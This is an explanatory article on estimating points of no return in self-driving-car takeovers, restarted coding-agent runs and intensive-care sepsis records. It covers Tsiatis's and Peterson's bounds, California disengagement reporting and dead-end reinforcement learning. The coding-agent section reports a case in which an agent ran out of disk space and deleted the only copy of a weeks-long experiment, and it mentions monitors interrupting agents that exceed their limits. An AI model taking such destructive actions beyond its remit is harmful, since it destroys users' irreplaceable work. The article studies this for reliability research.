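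Tsiatis's result holds because random takeovers, unrelated to danger, can always explain the record. At each moment, a certain share of the remaining drives crash and a certain share are interrupted by a driver. A model can draw crashes and takeovers independently, using those shares as the probabilities. If time is divided finely enough that both never happen at once, the model reproduces the record on average, whatever the real connection between danger and takeovers. Because the probabilities come from the record itself, no record can rule this model out, and a larger sample only makes the shares more precise.

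### Peterson's bounds and what narrows them

The record does limit the possible figures. As with the monitored agent runs, we get the lowest by assuming that none of the drives interrupted so far would have crashed, and the highest by assuming that all of them would have. Statisticians call these limits Peterson's bounds, after a 1976 paper. In the example, they are 7% and 37% at two seconds, and 21% and 72% at four.

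Bedford and Meilijson note in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* that these bounds are the best possible at any single time but not for the whole curve. The true share must rise between two times by at least the share of cars that crashed in that interval. If 37% of the cars would have crashed by two seconds, then at least 51% would have crashed by four, because another 14% did crash in between. A figure of 40% at four seconds is within the bounds for that time but is incompatible with 37% at two seconds.

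For Waymo's safety-driver miles, the bounds are so wide that they are almost useless. The lower limit is the observed rate of 3.1 contacts per million miles. The upper limit assumes that all of the takeovers, of which there were at least 29,000, prevented a contact, which gives more than 4,700 per million miles. The simulated rate of 7.5 is very close to the lower limit, and it depends entirely on the simulator and the models of road users.

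Analysts can narrow the range without a simulator by making assumptions about the drivers. Suppose that interrupted drives were at least as dangerous as the others, which seems reasonable because the drivers' job is to watch for danger. In the example, the lower limit at four seconds then rises from 21% to the 40% that random takeovers would give. Suppose also that an interrupted drive, if left alone, would never have had more than twice the crash hazard of one still under software control. Then at most 22 of the 30 drives interrupted at one second would have crashed, and at most 14 of the 21 interrupted at three seconds. Together with the 21 real crashes, these give a lower upper limit of 57%. The factor of two has to come from outside the record, for example from engineers who review a sample of takeovers.

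Measurements of a test car's circumstances, such as speed, rain or traffic density, can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which such measurements overcome Tsiatis's result. The conditions include a specific mathematical form for how the measurements change the timing of each event, so this method also requires an assumption, though a different one.

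No statistics are needed to see that a driver who switches off the software on an empty street to park for the night has not prevented a collision with another car. Most takeovers appear to have been harmless, so excluding such cases could drastically lower the upper limit. For the remaining cases, someone still has to judge what the software and the other road users would have done without the takeover.

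### What takeovers reveal about timing

Besides helping to estimate whether the software would have crashed, takeovers give some information about the point of no return, here the last moment at which a safety driver could still have avoided the contact. A successful takeover 1.2 seconds after a hazard appears shows that recovery was still possible then. If the driver takes over at that moment and the car is still hit, recovery was probably no longer possible, although the driver may have braked badly.

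Each takeover therefore shows whether the point of no return had passed by that moment, but not its exact time. Statisticians call such records current-status data. A blood test that shows whether somebody has ever had an infection produces the same kind of record. The point of no return is right-censored if the takeover succeeds, because it had not yet been reached, and left-censored if the takeover fails, because it had already passed.

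A group of similar episodes can still yield an estimate. Suppose that another car cuts in front of a test car on six occasions, and that each time there would be a collision if the safety driver did nothing. The times below are in seconds after the other car begins to move over:

| Time of takeover | Result | Starting value | Estimated share past the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Avoided | 0 | 0 |
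| 0.9 | Hit | 1 | ⅓ |
| 1.2 | Avoided | 0 | ⅓ |
| 1.5 | Avoided | 0 | ⅓ |
| 1.8 | Hit | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | Hit | 1 | 1 |

The starting value is 1 if the takeover failed and 0 if it succeeded. The share of episodes past the point of no return cannot fall over time, because an episode cannot recover once it has passed that point. The starting values drop from 1 at 0.9 seconds to 0 at 1.2 seconds, which breaks this rule.

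The pool-adjacent-violators method repairs such drops by averaging. It first replaces the values at 0.9 and 1.2 seconds with their average, ½. The next value, 0 at 1.5 seconds, is lower than ½, so the method replaces all three with their average, ⅓. No value is now lower than the one before it, so the calculation stops. Of all the curves that never fall, this one makes the six results most probable. It puts the typical point of no return between 1.5 and 1.8 seconds, where the estimated share passes one half.

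Six cases are far too few to base a safety rule on. If the takeover at 1.8 seconds had succeeded, the estimate would have been ¼ from 0.9 to 1.8 seconds, and the typical point of no return would have moved to between 1.8 and 2.1 seconds. Halving the error of this curve also takes about eight times as many cases, compared with about four times as many for an ordinary average.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the timing of a takeover doesn't depend on how urgent the situation is, but good drivers intervene earlier when things look worse. Suppose that in three of six new episodes the other car cuts in sharply and the point of no return comes at 1.3 seconds. In the other three, it drifts over gently and the point of no return comes at 2.2 seconds. The drivers take over at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 seconds in the sharp cases and at 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1 seconds in the gentle ones.

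All six takeovers succeed, so every starting value is 0 and no averaging is needed. The method therefore estimates that no episode has passed the point of no return by 2.1 seconds, but half of them passed it at 1.3 seconds. A company relying on this estimate might tell its drivers that they can safely wait two seconds, which would be too late in every sharp case. More data from the same drivers would produce the same error. If drivers reacted later in the worst situations, perhaps because those were harder to spot, the failures would cluster at late times and the method could overstate how many of the gentle cases were already past the point of no return.

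Without the assumption, the same six takeovers give only a range for the share of episodes that were unrecoverable at 1.5 seconds. The three gentle cases are known to have been recoverable then, because their drivers succeeded at that time or later. Whether the three sharp cases were still recoverable is unknown, because their drivers had already intervened. The unrecoverable share could therefore be anywhere from none to half, and the true share is half.

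Waymo's data resemble this example. In simulation, 29 takeovers would have ended in contact if the software had kept driving, and the safety drivers avoided 27 of those contacts. These 27 cases show that the drivers acted early enough, but not how much time was left. In the other two, the drivers apparently acted too late to prevent contact but early enough to make it milder, so whether these cases count as failures depends on the definition of harm.

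An analyst could use a simulator to measure the remaining time directly, delaying the safety driver's braking by a tenth of a second at a time until the cars touched. This would inspect one episode many times instead of once. The result would depend on the same models of other road users, and on a model of how hard the safety driver brakes.

### Disengagement reports in California

Few companies publish simulations like Waymo's. For more than a decade, the main public record of takeovers came from California, where companies need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies have had to report every year since 2014 how often safety drivers took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The rules call such a takeover a disengagement. The latest reports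 cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Nearly half of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly.

The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies, but people use them that way. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the self-driving company Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and called the data "[not] exactly a vote of confidence". The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have tested on harder roads. It may also have told its drivers to step in sooner, which would raise the number of disengagements while making the tests safer. The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, for the reason Tsiatis proved.

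Companies also criticised the reports, telling the DMV that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons that have little to do with safety. The DMV agreed, concluding in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. But the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement more narrowly, as a deactivation after a detected failure or when safe operation required it. If some companies followed the narrow wording and others reported more, their totals were not comparable.

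California ended the requirement in rules that it adopted on 28 April 2026 and announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies that test with a safety driver must instead file monthly reports of every takeover made in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. This duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which is 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that the California Teamsters, a labour union, have promised to challenge the rules in court and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

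The California DMV requires companies to report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company cannot leave out a takeover because a simulator like Waymo's predicted, perhaps wrongly, that there would be no crash. Companies must report the time, place and cause of each failure, but not how close the car came to a collision. The DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the failure, including speeds and distances to other road users. An investigator could use that data to attempt a stopping-distance calculation like the one that was possible for Tempe.

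The new definition fixes the problem of routine takeovers but may create a larger one, because the public record could omit some of the takeovers that prevented the worst crashes. In all eight of the most serious contacts that Schwall and colleagues describe, five of them simulated, another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. In the simulated ones, the software often detected the danger and braked but could not stop in time. If that counts as software working normally, a safety driver who prevents such a crash has not responded to a system failure, and the company need not report the takeover. However, the reporting form includes the actions of other road users in its list of causes, so the DMV may interpret the rule more broadly.

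## Restarting failed coding agents from the middle of a task

Waymo had to simulate what would have happened after each takeover, because nobody can put a real street back to how it was. When an AI agent repairs code in a container (an isolated workspace on a computer), however, researchers can rebuild the files and messages it had at any step and let it carry on from there. They can estimate the recovery probability directly by doing this many times and counting the successes.

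### Labelling the decisive error

Most research on failed agents has looked for the mistake that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a success. If a run contains several, they choose the earliest.

A decisive error can come before the point of no return, while the agent can still recover, as the misread configuration file did in the example of the deleted database. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake.

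The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that every later step is correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any solvable task decisive, however trivial, because a run with no further mistakes will succeed. If the agent continues on its own instead, it may fail for another reason, so the correction only changes its chance of success.

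People and AI models usually label the decisive error by reading the log. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs for Zhang, Yin and colleagues, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The best automated method picked the same step as the experts 14.2% of the time.

AI models have improved since then but still miss most first mistakes. Rahman and colleagues had two people label each of 2,518 runs. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to something that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and that led away from any path to a solution. The annotators' agreement on the step was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of six AI models found the first mistake in 26.8% of coding runs.

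Annotators agree less without such a rule. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts labeled 289 runs with no guidance on what a good run looks like, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. A clear rule can make annotators more consistent, but their agreement does not prove that the step they chose decided the outcome.

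*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an AI model the correct solution and had it propose a small correction at each step in turn. Testing a correction requires rerunning the agent from that step. The earliest correction that led to success marked the decisive error. The published algorithm tries each correction once, so luck can mislead it. Suppose an agent would succeed one time in five from any early step, with or without a correction. There is then an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten reruns succeeds by luck, and the algorithm would label the first such step as the decisive error.

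*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) criticises such reruns as unstable, because changing one step often changes everything that follows. Its method uses the same definition of a decisive error but only reads the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead reruns each step many times and compares how often the agent succeeds, testing this approach on synthetic examples.

### Measuring the chance of recovery at each step

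Shen and colleagues did this with 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which tests check the agent's solution. Their main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download. It attempted each task eight times, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt.

The agent solved 77 of the tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Shen and colleagues studied failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times. If an agent never solves a task, its chance of success starts near zero and has little room to fall. The results therefore describe tasks of middling difficulty for this agent.

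To rebuild a moment in a run, the researchers started a new container and repeated the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared its output and the changed files with the record, ignoring differences such as timestamps. They dropped any run that did not match, which left 47 failed runs. The agent then received its recorded messages and continued with a new random seed and the steps left from its original 100.

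The researchers first restarted each failed run eight times from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring checkpoints, they tested the steps in between. They then raised the number of restarts to 32 on each side of the largest drop. A failed run needed 331 restarts on average, including 55 used only to test labels from AI judges.

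In one run, the agent was fixing a problem with the spacing of subfigures in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts:

| Step | What the agent did | Successful restarts from just after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Read the code for subfigures | 9 of 32 |
| 6 | Searched for a different part of the program, believing that it controlled the spacing | 0 of 32 |
| 17 | Stated its wrong diagnosis in full | 1 of 16 |
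| 49 | Ran a test, which passed | 0 of 16 |

The search at step 6 did not change the code, but the agent had settled on a wrong idea. Three of the four AI judges placed the first mistake at step 17, and the fourth judge placed it at step 49.

Across the 47 runs, the largest drop typically came 28% of the way through. In 35 of them, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, so a record of only the code changes would often start too late to include it.

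In 30 runs, no single step accounted for half or more of the total loss. In one of these, the success rate fell gradually over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a wrong explanation. It makes little sense to look for a decisive error in such a run. Even the full procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time when Shen and colleagues simulated repeating it on the same curves.

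### How many failed restarts are enough

A point of no return requires evidence that the chance of success is low, and a few failed restarts provide very little. If the true chance is p, then n independent restarts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest chance still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten restarts fail, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's success rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or 26%, so the agent might still succeed about one time in four.

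| Restarts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

When all eight restarts from a checkpoint failed, Shen and colleagues increased the number to 24 and calculated a one-sided 95% upper limit on the chance of success, to test whether that chance was below their 15% threshold. They used Wilson's method, an approximation that gives 10% for no successes in 24, slightly below the exact 12%. Either limit is low enough to certify the step as a point of no return, but a single success in 24 would raise the limit above the threshold. They then searched backwards for the earliest step that met the same standard.

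In a run on the Requests software library, the first eight restarts from step 5 all failed, but one of the next 16 succeeded. An analyst who stopped after eight restarts might have declared the run lost at step 5. From step 10 of the same run, four of eight restarts succeeded.

*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) examines 636 failed attempts by language models at reasoning problems. It counts a position as recoverable if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. A position from which each continuation has a 20% chance of success would fail this test 17% of the time. The overall pattern of recovery becoming rarer later in a run is therefore more reliable than the result for any one position.

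Counting a run as recoverable if any attempt succeeds also makes the result depend on the number of attempts. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that more than 20% of failed reasoning runs had at least one successful continuation from the last valid step. More continuations could only raise that share. A company that gets only one attempt at recovery needs the success rate of a single attempt.

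For serious harms, even a 5% chance of recovery may be worth pursuing. To show that the chance is below 1%, an investigator needs 299 failed restarts from the same step, nearly as many as Shen and colleagues averaged for a whole run.

### A run that came back

Shen and colleagues certified a point of no return in all 47 runs. Their definition requires the chance of success to stay low at all later steps, but their procedure certifies one step without checking this.

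In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the researchers certified step 76 as the point of no return, but four of eight restarts from step 94 succeeded, as did all eight from step 96. By the definition, the point of no return therefore cannot have come before step 97. In the original run, the agent had apparently found a way forward that it rarely finds, then failed in the last few steps.

In four of the 47 runs, including this one, the certified step comes before the largest drop in the success rate. This kind of certificate shows that the agent's chances were poor at one step. To show that those chances never improved afterward, the researchers would have to test the later steps to the same standard.

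### Comparing the judges with the curves

Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to label the first mistake in the 47 failed runs and in ten successful ones, using the rule from Rahman and colleagues. Two of the models, both versions of GPT-6, gave the same answer in 52 of the 57 runs. The pair with the next highest agreement gave the same answer in 21 runs, including 14 of the failed runs and some successful runs in which both models found no mistake.

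For 66% of the labels on failed runs, the measured success rate did not drop at the labelled step. The judges named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of their 188 answers. The GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

These figures make the judges look slightly worse than they are. The researchers tested most labelled steps with only 16 restarts on each side, too few to reliably detect a small drop. If the chance of success truly fell from 50% to 40%, the test would show no drop about a third of the time. Another 43 of the 162 labels came after the certified point of no return, when the chance of success was usually too low to fall much further. Those labels come too late to help a rescuer, but they may still mark real mistakes. Since the largest drop is hard to locate even with hundreds of restarts, a judge that misses it by a step or two has made only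 a small error.

The labelling rule probably contributes to the mismatch. It requires judges to look for a step where the agent commits to something and to disregard passive reading. But in 81% of the steps with the largest drop, the agent only read files or other information. The agent's thinking at such a step can still count as a mistake, but a wrong idea is easier to spot once the agent has stated it in full or written it into the code.

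People may do little better. An annotator with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs, and the success rate did not drop at five of the ten labelled steps the researchers could check. Ten cases from one person are too few to conclude much about human judgement in general.

Labels may still help choose between finished attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on their labels and used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, and from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks.

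### When starting over is worth it

The curves can also show when an agent should start the task again from the beginning. Starting over uses up steps, so it helps only while enough remain. Shen and colleagues looked for the first step at which starting over would be at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They calculated that starting over at that step would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while starting over at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08.

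This comparison is biased towards the measured points. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed their method would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, but they penalised the judges for every successful run the judges flagged. On the failed runs alone, restarting at the measured points would have rescued 29%, compared with 32% at the labels of either GPT-6 judge and 37% at step 10 of every run. The calculated advantage therefore depends on the method leaving successful runs alone, which the study did not test.

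The researchers also tested starting over from scratch on the 30 runs that had a measured restart point, with eight attempts for each. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing.

In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Starting over at step 0 is the same as continuing, so any predicted gain must come from chance differences between samples. The published results for each run support this. In those 13 runs, the fresh attempts succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17, they succeeded 49% of the time, against an estimated 25%. The 25% is probably a little low, because the selection rule favours steps whose estimates were low by chance, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that starting over helped.

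### What a restart cannot reproduce

A restart is informative only if it recreates the original situation. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 70 of the 94 runs they tried. Most of the other 24 printed values that change every time, such as random tokens, so the study under-represents work that involves randomness.

A copy can also look perfect and still behave differently from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script instead of an AI model. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

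The saved files were identical, but they left out the computer's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. When the researchers restored that position too, all 24 states matched the original. The task's final result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

How much such a mismatch matters depends on the question. A researcher estimating the chance of recovery needs tools to fail as often as they did originally. The same failures have to happen at the same moments only if the researcher wants to know what one particular run would have done next. Shen and colleagues were estimating chances, and in the five tasks they checked, restarts from step 0 succeeded about as often as the original attempts.

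The number of steps left also affects where the largest drop appears. The agent reached its step limit in 31% of all restarts. When the researchers repeated part of the test on ten runs with a full 100 steps after each restart, the largest drop moved later in four of them. The second agent ran on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and solved 34% of attempts, compared with 68% for the main agent. In its 60 failed runs, the judges' labels again mostly missed the drops. However, 58% of its restarts ran out of steps, and the largest drop moved later in all ten runs tested with a full 100. Many of its points of no return may only mark when it had too few steps left to finish.

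A fresh start could also succeed after the original agent could no longer recover. In a run on the scikit-learn software library, the certified point of no return was step 19, but seven of eight fresh starts succeeded within the number of steps remaining. The agent had not yet edited the project's code at step 19, so the main obstacle was what it had already read and concluded.

Shen and colleagues considered only what happens when the same agent carries on, so for anyone with more options, such as handing the run to a stronger agent, failure became unavoidable no earlier than the dates they give. Another option is to restore an earlier state while letting the agent keep notes on what went wrong. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* that this raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

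Researchers can rewind only what they control. *AgentRewind* can restore an agent's messages and working environment, but no such system can unsend an email or reverse a stranger's decision. Shen and colleagues ran their agents without network access, and a failure meant only that the code did not pass its tests.

That measure of failure would miss some of the worst outcomes. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. A recovery curve based on the benchmark's tests would show the agent as likely to succeed even as it deleted the data.

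Investigators could still study such harm by restarting the agent shortly before the deletion, in a copy with dummy files, and counting how often it deletes them. The same method could help with runs that a monitor interrupted. An operator could continue each one many times in an isolated copy to estimate the chance that it would have caused harm, instead of assuming that all or none of them would have. If the agent was dealing with other people or companies, as in some of the incidents where agents exceeded their limits, the copy would need to simulate them, and the estimate would depend on how realistically they behaved.

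## Learning when a patient is past saving from intensive-care records

Researchers can't rerun a patient's treatment with a different drug, as they can rerun a coding agent with a different action. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used only old hospital records to try to learn when a patient could no longer be saved. They studied sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs.

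Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to good outcomes over a series of decisions. Such a program usually learns by trial and error, as in chess, but this one could learn only from a fixed set of decisions that doctors had already made.

### Dead-ends and the hope of recovery

Fatemi and colleagues define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. A patient who enters one has passed the strictest kind of point of no return, because the probability of recovery is zero under every available treatment.

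The method finds dead-ends by assigning a value, Q_D(s, a), to each treatment a in each state s. Death counts as −1 and recovery as 0, and the value is the average result if doctors choose the best treatments from then on. So −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. A state is a dead-end if every treatment in it has a value of −1.

In an invented example, a patient in state X can receive treatment A or B. A cures 50% of patients and leads to state Y for the rest, where both treatments always end in death. B cures 70% of patients, and the rest die. If death scores −1 and a cure scores 0, both treatments have a value of −1 in Y, so in X, A has a value of 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 and B has a value of −0.3. A patient in Y may live for days, but the last chance of a cure was in X.

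A second value function, Q_R, assigns 1 to recovery and 0 to death, so its value is the highest achievable probability of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues train a separate neural network for each function and use Q_R to confirm the results from Q_D. But if every stay ends in death or recovery, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D. Comparing the networks can catch training errors, but both learn from the same records, so their agreement is not independent evidence that a patient was beyond saving.

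The values also limit how often doctors may choose a treatment:

probability of choosing a in state s ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

In an example from Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, doctors should choose a treatment no more than 20% of the time if it has more than an 80% risk of leading to a dead-end or immediate death. This rule ignores the alternatives. If the best treatment for a gravely ill patient carries an 80% risk and all the others carry 90%, doctors who follow the rule must choose a worse treatment at least 80% of the time. The values are more useful for raising warnings, which is how Fatemi and colleagues mainly use them.

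One set of vital signs describes a patient's state poorly, so the method uses another neural network to compress the patient's history into 64 numbers. The network updates these every four hours from 44 measurements and the last treatment, and is trained to predict the next measurements. The method can then judge a treatment that led one patient to a given state by what happened to another patient after that state. It needs to combine parts of different patients' stays in this way because 25 treatment choices every four hours allow about 60 quadrillion different sequences over two days. But combining stays is valid only if the 64 numbers capture everything in a patient's past that affects the outcome.

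### How early the flags appeared

The records came from 19,611 sepsis patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of these patients, 1,881 died. Each record covers up to 72 hours, from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The 25 treatments combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Fatemi and colleagues set aside 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died to test the method.

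A state received a red flag if the median value of its 25 treatments fell below −0.25 for Q_D and below 0.75 for Q_R. The limits for a yellow flag were −0.15 and 0.85. The yellow columns below appear to leave out patients with a red flag:

| Hours before the record ended | Red flag, died | Red flag, survived | Yellow flag, died | Yellow flag, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
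| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Well over half of the patients who died had no flag even four hours before the end. But red flags were rarely false alarms. If the 24-hour percentages applied to the whole test group, about 30 patients who died and three who survived would have had a red flag.

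A model that predicts death well may not detect dead-ends well. In a true dead-end, every treatment has a value of −1, meaning certain death. A red flag requires only that about half the treatments have an estimated risk of death above 25% (a value below −0.25), so the patient might still have a good chance of survival. Fatemi and colleagues chose this threshold because it best separated the patients who died from those who lived. They used −0.7 in a small artificial maze, where the program could try every move. They warn that red flags "should not be interpreted as mathematical dead-ends with full precision".

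A value of −0.25 is also only roughly a 25% risk. Deaths were rare, so the researchers showed the networks extra examples of the last step before a death, which biases the estimated risk upward. But networks of this kind tend to overrate treatments, which biases it downward.

A flagged patient's recovery proves that the state was not a dead-end, but a death does not prove that it was, because another treatment might have saved the patient. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 test patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first flag, red or yellow, and 16 hours after it. Of these, 77 survived, so a first flag signaled danger but usually not a dead-end.

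The researchers also flagged individual treatments. At 24 hours before the end, they flagged 12.2% of the treatments given to patients who died, and concluded that these treatments reduced the chance of survival. At that point, 10.6% of those patients were in states where the typical treatment would also have been flagged, so many of the flagged treatments may have looked bad only because the patient was so ill.

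### Treatments nobody tried

An investigator who calls a state a dead-end has to know that every treatment fails there. Suppose 40 similar patients reach the same state. Thirty receive treatment A, ten receive B, none receives C, and all 40 die. By the formula for failed restarts, A could save up to about 10% of such patients and B up to 26%, at 95% confidence. C could save anywhere from none to all, and more records of patients on A and B would not narrow that range.

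The method still has to give C a value. If all values start at −1, C looks fatal because nothing ever corrects its starting value, a problem Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge. If a neural network estimates C's value from other states, the estimate can instead be too high. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such methods may overrate treatments with little data behind them.

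The pessimistic starting value also matters for one of the method's main selling points, Microsoft's claim that it provably requires exponentially less data than standard methods. The argument is that dead-ends lead only to death or to other dead-ends, so a program can learn their values without learning those of other states. But Fatemi and colleagues make this argument for values that start at −1, the same assumption that makes untried treatments look fatal.

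They use the median value so that a few extreme estimates don't decide a flag. But whether a patient can be saved depends on the best treatment, not the median one. They also find that the fifth-best of the 25 treatments had a clearly higher value than the one the doctors gave, and conclude that better options were available. Chance errors would produce some of this gap. If all 25 treatments were equally good and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the fifth-best would look about 4.5 points better than it was.

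The method also covers only fluids and vasopressors. One of the three patients described in detail had a severe infection with dying tissue in the abdominal wall, and the method cannot show whether surgery or a different antibiotic would have helped.

One partial remedy is to consider only the treatments that doctors in the data used in each state. *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* does this because not all 25 treatments are available in every state. A dead-end then means only that none of those treatments would work.

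*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) instead lowers the values of treatments that are missing from the data. This pessimism is sensible when a program recommends treatments, because it discourages doctors from taking a risk on an unknown drug. But when the program is used to judge whether a patient can still be saved, it makes the program more likely to classify a patient as past saving too soon.

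Their method also estimates the full range of possible outcomes and scores a treatment by the average of the worst ones, such as the worst 10%. On 6,188 newer patients from the same hospital, the two changes improved the separation between patients who died and survivors from 0.66 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Flags appeared about 10 hours earlier on average.

Killian and colleagues report that flags also came earlier for survivors, by a similar amount, so earlier flags do not mean that the method found the point of no return more accurately. The worst-case score helps explain why. A patient either dies or survives, so if the risk of death is 10% or more, the worst 10% of outcomes are all deaths. A perfectly trained network would therefore give a patient with a 10% risk the same score as one in a dead-end. The effect is less sharp in real networks, but the score is still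 better suited to early warning than to detecting irreversibility.

Another approach is to report how much is unknown. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) concerns reporting intervals for treatments that the data do not support. Without further assumptions, the interval for treatment C would be 0% to 100%. Simulated patients allow a more direct test, because researchers can give them any treatment. The 2026 benchmark trains programs on fixed records from simulated patients, then tests them in the same simulators. This can expose a method that classifies treatable patients as past saving, but the results apply to real patients only as far as the simulation is realistic.

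### Severity that the chart leaves out

Even common treatments can look harmful if doctors respond to something that is missing from the data, such as a patient's colour or how the patient reacts to touch. In this invented example, 200 patients have identical charts, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of them are gravely ill:

| Patients | High dose: deaths | Low dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|
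| Moderately ill | 1 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Gravely ill | 63 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| All | 64 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The high dose lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in both groups. But a program that uses only the charts calculates a death rate of 64% on the high dose and 26% on the low dose, and would recommend the better treatment at most 36% of the time.

The same problem can make a treatable patient look past saving. If doctors use a last-resort treatment only on people who are visibly dying, the treatment will fail in almost every recorded case. A less ill patient with the same chart will then appear to have no treatment that could save them.

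Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and patients who died had similar values and organ-failure scores before their first flag, which they say "rejects the argument that survivors and nonsurvivors are inherently different". But hidden severity is by definition absent from the recorded measurements. The values were also bound to be similar around the first flag, because the researchers aligned the patients at the moment each crossed the same threshold.

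They also point out that 89.3% of the patients who died had no flag in their first eight hours, which suggests that most could still have been saved when they arrived. That is plausible, but a missing flag is weak evidence because most of these patients had none even four hours before the end. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments.

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. In the example, we could assume that patients who did not get a given dose would have died on it at between half and twice the rate of those who did. Under that assumption, between 48% and 82% of the 200 patients would have died if all had received the high dose, and between 20% and 39% if all had received the low dose. The low dose still wrongly looks better.

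If the assumed factor rises from two to about 2.5, the ranges begin to overlap and the data no longer favour either dose. The true factor for the high dose is four, because 64% of the patients who received it died, while only 16% of the others would have died if given it. Doctors cannot learn this factor from the analysis. They can learn only that the result depends on hidden severity changing the death rate by less than about 2.5 times, and they must judge whether that is realistic.

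### When a hopeless prognosis causes the death

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* found that 123 of 170 in-hospital deaths from brain injury at two Dutch hospitals came after staff withdrew life support. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because the patient's death appears to confirm the prognosis.

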